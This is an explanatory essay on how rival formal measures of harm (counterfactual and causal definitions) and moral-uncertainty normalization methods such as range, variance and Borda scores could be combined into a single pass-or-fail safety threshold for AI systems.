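# Combining Rival Measures of Harm into One Verifiable Safety Threshold

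## Rival harm measures and a single pass-or-fail check

A safety threshold for an AI system is a limit on the harm that the system may cause or risk before a developer or regulator refuses to approve it. Applying a threshold requires putting a number on harm, and people disagree about how to do so, since some would count lost welfare and others breaches of rights. Each view yields a harm measure, which is a function that assigns higher numbers to systems or behaviours that are more harmful under that view's definition of harm.

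Two fields are relevant to this problem. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct, and have proposed combining rival theories by rescaling their scores, counting ranks or imagining a bargain between them. Computer scientists who work on formal verification develop proofs that a system stays within a stated limit. No published work appears to join the two fields, so the links between them have to be derived.

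In a hypothetical case, a regulator scores two systems on expected welfare loss and on rights violations per thousand sessions. System T, which the regulator already accepts as safe enough, scores (23, 0). A candidate, X, scores (16, 2). The regulator adds each system's two scores and passes X if its total is no higher than T's. X passes, with 18 against 23. If a colleague instead records violations per ten thousand sessions, X scores (16, 20) and fails, with 36 against 23, even though neither system has changed.

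Adding the raw scores sets an exchange rate between the two measures that nobody chose. X passes as long as one violation per thousand sessions counts for no more than 3.5 units of welfare loss, because 16 + 2 × 3.5 = 23. The rate was 1 in the regulator's version and 10 in the colleague's. Weighting the measures by credence, the degree of belief placed in each, does not fix this. With a credence of one half in each, the totals become 9 against 11.5 in the regulator's version and 18 against 11.5 in the colleague's, so the verdict still depends on the unit.

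### The parts of a formal guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the modelled system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does. In the paper's formal version, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for acting) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, whose edge is the threshold.

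Dalrymple and colleagues restrict values to between 0 and 1 so that a system can satisfy a specification completely and is then under no pressure to keep optimising. The restriction also means that a welfare loss of 16 or 23 cannot enter the specification directly. Someone must first divide the loss by a maximum or replace it with the probability that it exceeds some level. Choosing that maximum or level sets the scale before verification begins.

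Any such guarantee is relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy is too narrow a test of the model, because errors in memory, evaluation or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

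What the method can guarantee today depends on the system being checked. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the models and methods of that time could not support strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) provide a narrower guarantee for agents that use terminals and software tools under a written security policy. Some of the policy's conditions rely on fallible detectors, such as those for personal data. They compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates the policy, and the bound holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.

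A bound of this kind can serve directly as a pass-or-fail test. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and reject an action when their estimate of its probability exceeds a limit C. They illustrate the estimate with an imagined committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is true. Because one member is right, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts cannot be lower than the true probability, whereas the average prediction could be. In practice the members are not equally credible, so the method searches for a theory that is plausible on the evidence and pessimistic about the action.

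The unit of risk also matters, because a limit that looks strict for each action can be very loose for a whole run. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, with an "explosion" ending the run whenever the reward passed a set level. When the limit on each action's probability of harm was 10% (C = 0.1), the agent often died even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to about 93%.

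The approach is neutral between definitions of harm because it requires only that harm be an event, something that either happens or does not. Users of a numerical measure must first choose a cut-off, such as "a welfare loss above 20", because a score such as 16 is not itself an event.

### Two formal definitions of harm

The two best-developed formal measures rest on causal models. A causal model lists variables and gives equations for how each depends on the others. Background factors, such as a patient's genes, are set outside the model. With such a model, one can ask what would have happened to the same patient under a different action.

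Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Let a be the action taken, x the context, y the outcome, ā the default action and U the person's utility, a number for how well off the person is. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y′ of the default action, and P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given everything that did happen. The maximum with zero keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off. To forecast the harm of an action, one averages h over its possible outcomes.

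Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d in place of a default action. On their yes-or-no definition an action harms a person if it leaves the person below d and if, in addition, taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The same authors turned the test into a quantity in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). For an actual outcome o and a better outcome o′ that an alternative would have brought about, the harm is

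max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. Their tipping example shows what the minimum does. A waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and custom sets the default at 0.2, a tip of 20 dollars. Alice has only 5 dollars and leaves 1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because no available action could have reached the default.

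The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in countries where they don't, even though the causal structure is the same.

This definition uses "caused" in a technical sense. Under the ordinary test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues also let the analyst hold some other facts at their actual values while changing the action. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence because it cannot stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The passenger, Bob, is injured and has a utility of 0.5. He would have had 0 after the collision and 1 if unhurt. If the analyst removes the swerve but holds fixed the fact that no collision took place, Bob is unhurt. With a default utility of 1, the swerve therefore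 harmed him by 0.5 under their formula. The formula of Richens and colleagues, with "do nothing" as the default action, gives zero harm because doing nothing would have left him worse off. Both figures are derived from the published formulas. Beckers and colleagues add that the manufacturer can still call the harm justified.

### Where the definitions disagree

Both groups have analyzed the same medical case, in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

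Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are allergic to it and would have recovered without treatment, who are 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, so it harms 20% of patients. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived under Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. No option would have saved the other 4%. The same reasoning applies to leaving everybody untreated, although neither group gives a figure for it. Of the 50% who die untreated, 92% would have survived under at least one treatment, so leaving everybody untreated harms 46% of all patients.

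| Option | Patients who die | Harmed, on the measure of Richens and colleagues | Harmed, on the measure of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% (derived) |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Both measures rank Treatment 1 as less harmful than Treatment 2, but this shared ranking does not help set a threshold. Both treatments pass a 12% limit on one measure and fail it on the other. The measures also rank Treatment 2 and no treatment in opposite orders.

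Beckers and colleagues mainly object that if no treatment is the default action, a hospital that treats nobody counts as harming nobody. They also object that the default action itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the action with itself and returns zero harm.

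Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline for comparison and need not be morally right. A researcher who reports a drug's effect also has to state what the drug is compared with, and for the allergic patient the natural comparison is no drug. Their decision rule maximises expected utility minus λ times the harm, where λ expresses how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm, so it does not minimise harm alone. For the values in the table, this rule ranks Treatment 2 above no treatment whenever λ is below 3, since 0.8 − 0.1λ then exceeds 0.5. This defence works for a decision rule, but much less well for a safety threshold, which usually has no utility term. If a threshold limits only harm and the baseline is withholding help, a system that withholds help passes automatically.

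Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the definition of Beckers and colleagues counts some harmless acts as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have in any case. But the definition allows the first sniper's not firing to be held fixed. The soldier would then have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues object to the 16% for Treatment 1 on the same grounds, because medicine normally reports a drug's harms against a placebo and describes a drug that is less effective than another as less beneficial. They add that the definition is impractical to compute outside small models.

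The soldier example is a problem for a measure meant to assign responsibility. It is less serious for a safety check, because overcounting harm errs towards caution, although it also means rejecting systems that did nothing wrong. Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it. A verifiable specification would therefore have to declare both the formula and the default in advance.

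### What the numbers mean

Whether two harm scores can be added depends on what their numbers carry, and measurement theory distinguishes three cases that matter here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores matters. A panel that grades violations as minor, serious or grave could code them 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 500 without changing its judgement. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the sizes of differences are also comparable, but the zero and the unit are conventions, so replacing each score h with ah + b, where a is positive, loses no information. A ratio scale, such as length or counts per session, has a true zero and only the unit is a convention, so h can be replaced only with ah.

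Both formal harm measures take their scale from utility, which decision theorists usually treat as an interval scale. Replacing U with aU + b, and changing the default utility in the same way, multiplies the harm by a, while b cancels out of both formulas. Each measure therefore has a true zero, at "no worse than the default", and an arbitrary unit. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* sets the worst utility at 0 and the best at 1 for simplicity. This convention fixes a unit within one model, but it gives no reason to think that a unit of one measure matters as much as a unit of another.

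A similar problem arises within a single measure when it is applied to several people. Beckers and colleagues observe in *Quantifying Harm* that summing harm over individuals assumes that a harm of 1 to one person should count the same as a harm of 1 to another. The assumption that equal scores count equally is even harder to defend across rival definitions of harm, because their scores may not describe the same kind of thing.

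### Why a threshold needs a zero

To choose between options, philosophers of moral uncertainty usually combine the options' choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighting each theory by the credence it deserves. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. Where each theory's scale has its zero doesn't affect the choice, because moving the zero adds the same amount to every option's total.

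Let hᵢ(s) be the score of system s on measure i, wᵢ the weight on that measure, and W(s) = Σ wᵢhᵢ(s) the weighted total. Adding a constant bᵢ to every score on measure i raises each system's total by the same amount, B = Σ wᵢbᵢ. The ranking and the difference W(s) − W(t) between any two systems therefore do not change.

A fixed limit K behaves differently, because the test W(s) ≤ K becomes W(s) + B ≤ K. Suppose the regulator sets K at 20 and adds the original scores. X totals 18 and passes. An economist then measures welfare loss from the best attainable state instead of from the status quo, which adds 5 to every system's score. X now totals 23 and fails, although it still scores 5 points lower than T.

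There are two ways to stop an added constant from changing the verdict. One is to use only measures with a true zero and state K in their units. The other is to use the tolerated system's score as the threshold, so that the test becomes W(X) ≤ W(T). Any added constant then appears on both sides and cancels, so after the economist's change X passes with 23 against 28. However, the regulator must then accept whatever harm T does as the standard. The comparison with T also corrects only for the choice of zero. Changing the unit of one measure still reverses the verdict, as it did when the colleague counted violations per ten thousand sessions.

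The philosophical literature did not need either remedy because an agent choosing among options needs to know only which is best. A regulator, however, may have only one system to evaluate. The regulator could treat refusal as a second option and ask which of the two is more choiceworthy, but each theory would then have to score refusal, and that score would serve the same purpose as the tolerated system.

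Unlike adding a constant, changing the default in a harm formula can change which option ranks as more harmful. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery brings a full cure, worth 1, but kills with a small probability p. With full health as the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medication and p for the surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default becomes 0.5, the figures are 0 and 0.5p. For p = 0.1, this change makes surgery the more harmful choice instead of the less harmful one. The ranking reverses because the formula assigns zero harm to every outcome above the default. A regulator who wants a stable zero therefore has to fix the default before scoring any system.

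### The union check

A regulator can also use a union check, which sets a separate limit cᵢ on each harm measure instead of adding the scores. A system s passes only if hᵢ(s) ≤ cᵢ for every i, so a low score on one measure can't make up for exceeding the limit on another.

The check needs neither an exchange rate nor credences, and no change of scale discussed so far affects its result. If we count violations per ten thousand sessions instead of per thousand, the scores and the limit are both multiplied by ten. If we add a constant to welfare loss, we add it to the limit too. An ordinal measure is enough, since any recoding that preserves the order leaves the same systems within the limit.

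A check that sets a separate ceiling on the probability of each harm fits the formal template of Dalrymple and colleagues. The template allows several specifications at once, and a single specification can be a conjunction of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching given states, which is the form these ceilings take.

The regulator still has to set the limits. If it takes them from T, they are 23 and 0, and X fails because of its two violations. With limits of 20 and 3, X passes and the tolerated system fails.

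When the limits are T's own scores, a system passes the union check only if it passes the weighted-sum test at every possible exchange rate, and any system that does so passes. If a system is no worse than T on every measure, its weighted sum is no higher than T's for any non-negative weights, but if it is worse on even one measure, its sum exceeds T's once that measure has enough weight. X passes the weighted test at rates up to 3.5 and fails above that, so the union check rejects it.

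This strictness has drawbacks. A system with no welfare loss and one violation in a million sessions would fail against T, even though T loses 23 units of welfare. Adding more harm measures can only shrink the set of systems that pass. The check also ignores credences, so a system can fail because of a measure the regulator thinks is almost certainly mistaken, just as it can because of one she fully believes. Even with a credence of 0.99 in the welfare measure and 0.01 in the rights measure, she would still have to reject X.

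## Arguments for equal influence through range, variance or ranks

Like the regulator, philosophers who weight choiceworthiness by credence must find an exchange rate between theories. Several try to derive it from the theories' own scores, using either the spread of the scores or the ranking of the options.

Their usual rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. If an agent has credence pᵢ in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, then

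EC(A) = Σ pᵢ · CWᵢ(A)

and the agent should choose the option with the highest total. The regulator's weighted total has the same form, with harm in place of choiceworthiness and the lowest total as the best.

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates the rule with a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug for a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. She is 50% confident that chimpanzee welfare matters. Giving the whole dose to the human is worth 100 on either view. Giving it to the chimpanzees is worth 0 if their welfare does not matter and 200 if it does. Splitting it leaves the human almost cured and the chimpanzees partly cured, which is worth 99 if chimpanzee welfare does not matter and 199 if it does. The expected values are 100, 100 and 149, so Susan should split the dose, even though splitting is not the best option on either view.

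An agent who followed only the likeliest theory would never split the dose. Her verdicts would also depend on how she counted theories, as *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) points out. Suppose she has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival. If she then distinguishes two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%, the rival becomes her likeliest theory, although both versions still recommend the same act. A regulator who used only the likeliest harm measure would have the same problem.

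Susan can add her numbers because a human recovery is worth 100 under both theories. Most pairs of theories have no such shared reference point, so the unit of each theory's scale is as arbitrary as the units of the regulator's harm measures.

### Matching two theories at a single point

One remedy is to use something two theories agree on as the common unit. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism, which counts every gain in wellbeing equally, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving the second person might serve as the unit.

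In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. If both women have lived 16 years, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 25 − 16 = 9 units of value under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. Equating these gains makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. If both have lived 64 years, the gains are 73 − 64 = 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round the second gain to 0.5 and get 18.) The two conversion rates are inconsistent, and there is no more reason to accept one than the other.

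Harm measures can fail in the same way. A welfare measure and a rights measure may both count two identical incidents as twice as bad as one, but the exchange rate between the measures will still depend on which incident the regulator uses to match them.

### The range rule and the idea of equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a different remedy in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). He treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Applied to harm measures, the rule replaces each score with

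rᵢ(s) = (hᵢ(s) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest scores on measure i in the reference set, the group of systems or options that fixes the scale. Counting violations per ten thousand sessions instead of per thousand multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the unit no longer matters.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with the following scores. Higher numbers are better here, and the last column rescales the second theory's scores to the same range as the first theory's.

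| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With equal credences, C beats B on the raw scores by 50 to 49.5. After rescaling, B wins with 9, while the other options score 5 each. That seems right, since B is nearly the best option on both theories.

Andrew Sepielli, another philosopher, objected that the rule is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about adding up people's utilities after setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. He observed that one could instead set each person's worst outcome at 0 and the sum of that person's utilities at 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*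 (2020) that if everyone has the same number of options, Sen's alternative amounts to equalizing the distance between the worst option and the average.

Lockhart had anticipated the charge and compared his rule to an election, in which every qualified voter has one vote regardless of how strongly they feel. Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, the calculation should reflect that.

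MacAskill and colleagues accept Sepielli's point for theories whose stakes can be compared. But where no fact settles the comparison, someone has to choose a scale, and a careless choice can let one theory determine every decision. Their example compares total utilitarianism, which values the sum of wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. If the scale makes the two theories' stakes equal in a world of one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population, because real populations run to billions. Making the stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead gives average utilitarianism almost all the influence. MacAskill and colleagues therefore want a scale that gives theories "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions.

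This defence covers only measures that lack a common scale. If one measure counts deaths and another counts minor privacy lapses, a regulator already knows something about their relative seriousness, and scaling them for equal influence would discard that knowledge. When some theories share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues keep it and rescale those theories together by a single factor. A regulator could do the same with two welfare measures in the same unit.

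### How the range rule favours all-or-nothing measures

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the range rule fails to give theories equal influence. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than saving ten billion lives or worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

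Under the range rule, scaled over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth. If a life saved and a life of agony count equally, the utilitarian range spans 20 billion lives, and a lie is justified only if it saves more than (0.01 / 0.99) × 20 billion, or about 200 million people. MacAskill and colleagues add that Sophie should not lie even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. On the same assumption, the lie would then have to save more than 200 people. (Both thresholds are derived.)

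The problem with the range rule is that it uses only the two extreme scores. On the absolutist theory, nearly every option scores at one extreme or the other, so most choices involve the full range. On the utilitarian theory, extreme scores are very rare, and ordinary choices involve a tiny part of the range. Harm measures can differ in the same way. One measure might record only whether a system ever violates a right, while another records welfare loss on a scale stretched by a single catastrophic system in the reference set. The yes-or-no measure would then decide most comparisons between ordinary systems under the range rule.

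The alternatives that Sepielli and Sen mentioned do worse in a simpler case. In a made-up example, nine options score 0 and one scores −10 on one theory, while nine score 0 and one scores +10 on a second. The theories are mirror images, so a rule for equal influence should give them equal weight. But the best option is 1 point above the average on the first theory and 9 points above it on the second. Equalizing that distance gives the first theory nine times the weight of the second, and equalizing the distance from the worst option to the average does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because of this asymmetry.

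### Variance normalization

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of spread that takes every score into account. Let m(r) be the weight of reference system r, with the weights summing to one. For n equally weighted systems, each weight is 1/n. The average score and the variance on measure i are

μᵢ = Σ m(r) · hᵢ(r) and σᵢ² = Σ m(r) · (hᵢ(r) − μᵢ)²

and the normalized score is

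zᵢ(s) = (hᵢ(s) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

which statisticians know as a z-score. It gives a system's distance from the average in standard deviations, the standard deviation σᵢ being the square root of the variance. A measure on which all systems score the same has no spread to divide by, but it can be left out because it never separates two systems.

In a comparison with the tolerated system T, the averages cancel and only the standard deviations matter. For the regulator's two measures, one rights violation per thousand sessions then counts for

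(w_R / w_W) · (σ_W / σ_R)

units of welfare loss, where w is the credence and the subscripts stand for rights and welfare. The candidate X passes if this rate is at most 3.5. The regulator has an exchange rate at last, but it comes from how much the reference systems happen to differ. If they barely differ in rights violations, σ_R is small and each violation counts heavily. Nothing in the formula reflects how serious a violation is.

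Variance normalization would weaken Sophie's absolutism. Suppose that under one theory, half of 100 options score 0 and half score 1, while under a second theory, 98 of the options score 0, one scores 0.5 and one scores −0.5. Both ranges are 1, so the range rule gives the theories equal weight. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so variance normalization gives the second theory about seven times the weight of the first.

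#### Distance from indifference

The geometric argument for variance starts from a uniform theory, on which all options are equally choiceworthy. A uniform theory never affects a decision, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory.

With two options, each theory is a point on a plane, and the uniform theories, which score both options equally, form the diagonal. If a theory scores the options −4 and 1, the nearest uniform theory scores both at the average, −1.5, and the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. A theory that scores them 3 and 4 is about 0.71 from the diagonal, so the first theory has five times as much influence before rescaling. With n equally weighted options, the nearest uniform theory scores every option at the average, and the distance is √n times the standard deviation, so equal distances require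 equal variances.

The argument assumes that distance is straight-line distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that two other standard definitions lead to different rules. Defining distance as the largest deviation on any one option supports the range rule, while defining it as the sum of the deviations supports equalizing the average deviation from the median.

The choice of scaling method can matter a good deal. Suppose measures P and Q each add 8 points for a fault, and one of four reference systems has a fault on P while two have faults on Q. The derived figures below show how many faults on Q equal one fault on P after scaling, when both measures are given equal credence.

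| Definition of distance | What the rule equalizes | Spread on P | Spread on Q | One P fault is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | Range | 8 | 8 | 1 Q fault |
| Straight line | Standard deviation | 3.46 | 4 | 1.15 Q faults |
| Sum of deviations | Average deviation from the median | 2 | 4 | 2 Q faults |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, but they note that it is the only one of these distances that treats all directions in the space alike. So the geometric argument excludes the rules of Sepielli and Sen but not the range rule. The case against the range rule relies on examples such as Sophie's.

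#### Equal voting power

The other argument for variance uses voting power, the probability that one vote decides an election when all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine an agent who does not yet know how her credence will divide among theories, and ask what happens if she shifts a tiny amount of it to one theory.

The shift usually doesn't change the decision. It reverses the order of options A and B only if their totals were almost equal, and the probability of a reversal is proportional to the gap between A and B on the theory that gains credence. If equal influence means an equal chance of changing the decision, the average gap between options must be the same on every theory. This gives another rule, which equalizes the mean absolute difference. Under this rule, one P fault in the example above counts as much as 1.33 Q faults.

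But some decisions matter more than others on a given theory. For a utilitarian, a choice about a pinprick matters less than a choice about a million lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of changing the decision by the size of the gain, which is again the gap between A and B, so the result is the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories must have equal variances to have equal expected gains.

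This seems circular, because measuring the gain already requires a unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the circularity by requiring that the agent measure gains on the same scale she uses to make decisions. They prove that only variance normalization meets this requirement.

The proof assumes that, before the agent settles her credences, her expectations are symmetric between options and the presence of one option gives her no evidence about which others are available. Real reference sets are unlikely to meet either condition. Regulators know in advance that some systems are safer than others, and the systems on the market at one time often resemble each other.

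The proof also concerns an agent who picks the best of several options, whereas a safety check compares each candidate with T. The same reasoning can be adapted, on the assumption that T stays in use whenever a candidate fails. A small shift of credence changes the verdict on candidate s with a probability proportional to the gap between s and T, and the gain is that gap. Equal say then requires each measure to have the same value of

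Σ m(s) · (hᵢ(s) − hᵢ(T))² = σᵢ² + (μᵢ − hᵢ(T))²

This is a derivation, not a published result. The adapted rule agrees with variance normalization if T is average on every measure. In the regulator's example, system T has no rights violations, so no other system does better on that measure. If T is average on welfare loss, the adapted rule gives rights violations less weight than variance normalization does.

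Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it for that reason. But Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search for a principled method had "in a certain sense" failed.

### Counting ranks

Range and variance are of no use for an ordinal measure, such as a panel's grades for violations. For theories of this kind, MacAskill and colleagues turn to a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. On a harm measure, a system's Borda score is the number of reference systems that are more harmful minus the number that are less harmful:

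Bᵢ(s) = #{r : hᵢ(r) > hᵢ(s)} − #{r : hᵢ(r) < hᵢ(s)}

The credence-weighted Borda score is B(s) = Σ wᵢBᵢ(s). A higher score means less harm, so a candidate passes if its score is at least as high as T's.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the Borda rule with a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent but fears that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal, 34% in one that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. If she follows the most likely theory, she convicts. The credence-weighted Borda scores are 0.68 for a retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction. The Borda rule therefore selects a retrial, taking into account that all three theories rank it first or second.

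The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that four axioms single out the Borda rule as a way of choosing winners from rankings:

- Neutrality: renaming the options makes no difference.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's top option wins.
- Consistency: if two groups of voters, choosing separately, would have some winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together.
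- Cancellation: if, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second, all the options tie.

For moral uncertainty, credence replaces the number of voters. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar argument for the Borda rule, combining cancellation with a requirement about how verdicts respond to changes in credence.

Of the axioms, a safety regulator has most reason to question cancellation. Suppose she has 50% credence in a measure that ranks three systems A, B, C from least to most harmful and 50% in one that ranks them C, B, A. Cancellation implies that all three tie, even though B is in the middle on both measures while A and C are each the most harmful system on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues answer that preferring B is a kind of risk aversion, and that agents who are risk-neutral when maximizing expected choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral here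 too. That reply is weaker for a regulator, whose job may well require risk aversion.

#### What ranks leave out

Ranks contain no information about the size of differences. In the table above, options A, B and C tie under the Borda rule, even though B scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. A regulator who used the rule would treat a welfare loss of 23 against 22 the same as a loss of 900 against 22, as long as no reference system's loss fell between 23 and 900.

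D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, make the same complaint about percentile ranks, which universities use to compare researchers across fields. They construct two groups of 100 values each. In the first, ten values are 6, one is 5 and the rest are 2. In the second, nine values are 6, one is 3 and the rest are 2. The 3 ranks higher in its group than the 5 does in its own, tenth rather than eleventh, but the 5 has the higher z-score, 2.09 compared with 0.55.

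Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, makes the opposite objection, that the Borda rule relies on more information than ranks contain. Adding Borda scores treats each step in a ranking as the same size, but a merely ordinal theory doesn't specify sizes. The economist Eric Maskin considers a similar feature an advantage. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, he argues that a voting rule should be able to respond to the intensity of preferences, and he derives the Borda rule by weakening a standard axiom just enough to allow this. Whether the number of options ranked between two others is evidence of intensity depends on how the options came to be on the list. In a reference set of AI systems, that number may reflect only how many similar products companies released.

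Tarsney recommends choosing from the "uncovered set" instead. This method compares options in pairs rather than adding ranks. Roughly, it discards an option only if another beats it directly and does at least as well against every other option. With only two harm measures, though, the one with more credence decides every comparison except those where it rates the two options equally, so the other measure has almost no effect. The method needs several measures to produce anything like a compromise.

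A regulator may have both numerical measures, such as a welfare loss, and ordinal ones, such as a panel's grades. For such mixtures, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest computing Borda scores for the ordinal theories, then rescaling those scores to the same variance as the other theories' values.

### Splitting one option into two

Variance and Borda scores share a weakness, which is that they depend on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues demonstrate it for variance with four options and two theories:

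| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

The average is 10 and the variance 54 on both theories, so neither needs rescaling. Suppose the agent then realizes that D is really two options that do not differ in any way that matters. With D listed twice, the variance becomes 59.2 on the first theory and 66.2 on the second. Equalizing the variances again cuts the second theory's weight by about 5% relative to the first, which is enough to change a close decision. At 39% credence in the first theory, D ranks above A before the split but below it afterwards (derived from the scores in the table).

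The Borda example is a trolley problem. A runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie flicks a switch, which would kill one person on another track, or pushes a large man into the train's path. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, then pushing, then doing nothing. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first and the other two options equal, and 30% in a more refined Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first, then flicking the switch, then pushing. The Borda scores are 0.5 for flicking the switch, 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for pushing, so she should flick the switch. If the switch can be flicked to the left or to the right, and Sophie lists these as separate options, each still scores 0.5 but doing nothing rises to 0.6, so she should now do nothing and let the five people die.

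Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, likewise finds the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to "clones" (minor variants of an option) and to options that are worse for everyone. The range rule avoids the problem with clones, because copying an option leaves the highest and lowest scores unchanged.

Clones are common in a market for AI systems, where a company may release many versions of one model. Suppose a reference set contains ten systems, nine with no rights violations and one with ten per thousand sessions. The standard deviation is 3. If the developer of the worst system registers eight near-copies of it, the standard deviation rises to 5 and each violation counts 40% less, so the system looks safer.

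### Weights on options and who sets them

To repair this, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving every option a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to one over the whole set. They call these weights a measure, in the mathematical sense, but "weights" avoids confusion with harm measures. When one option turns out to be two, its weight is divided between them.

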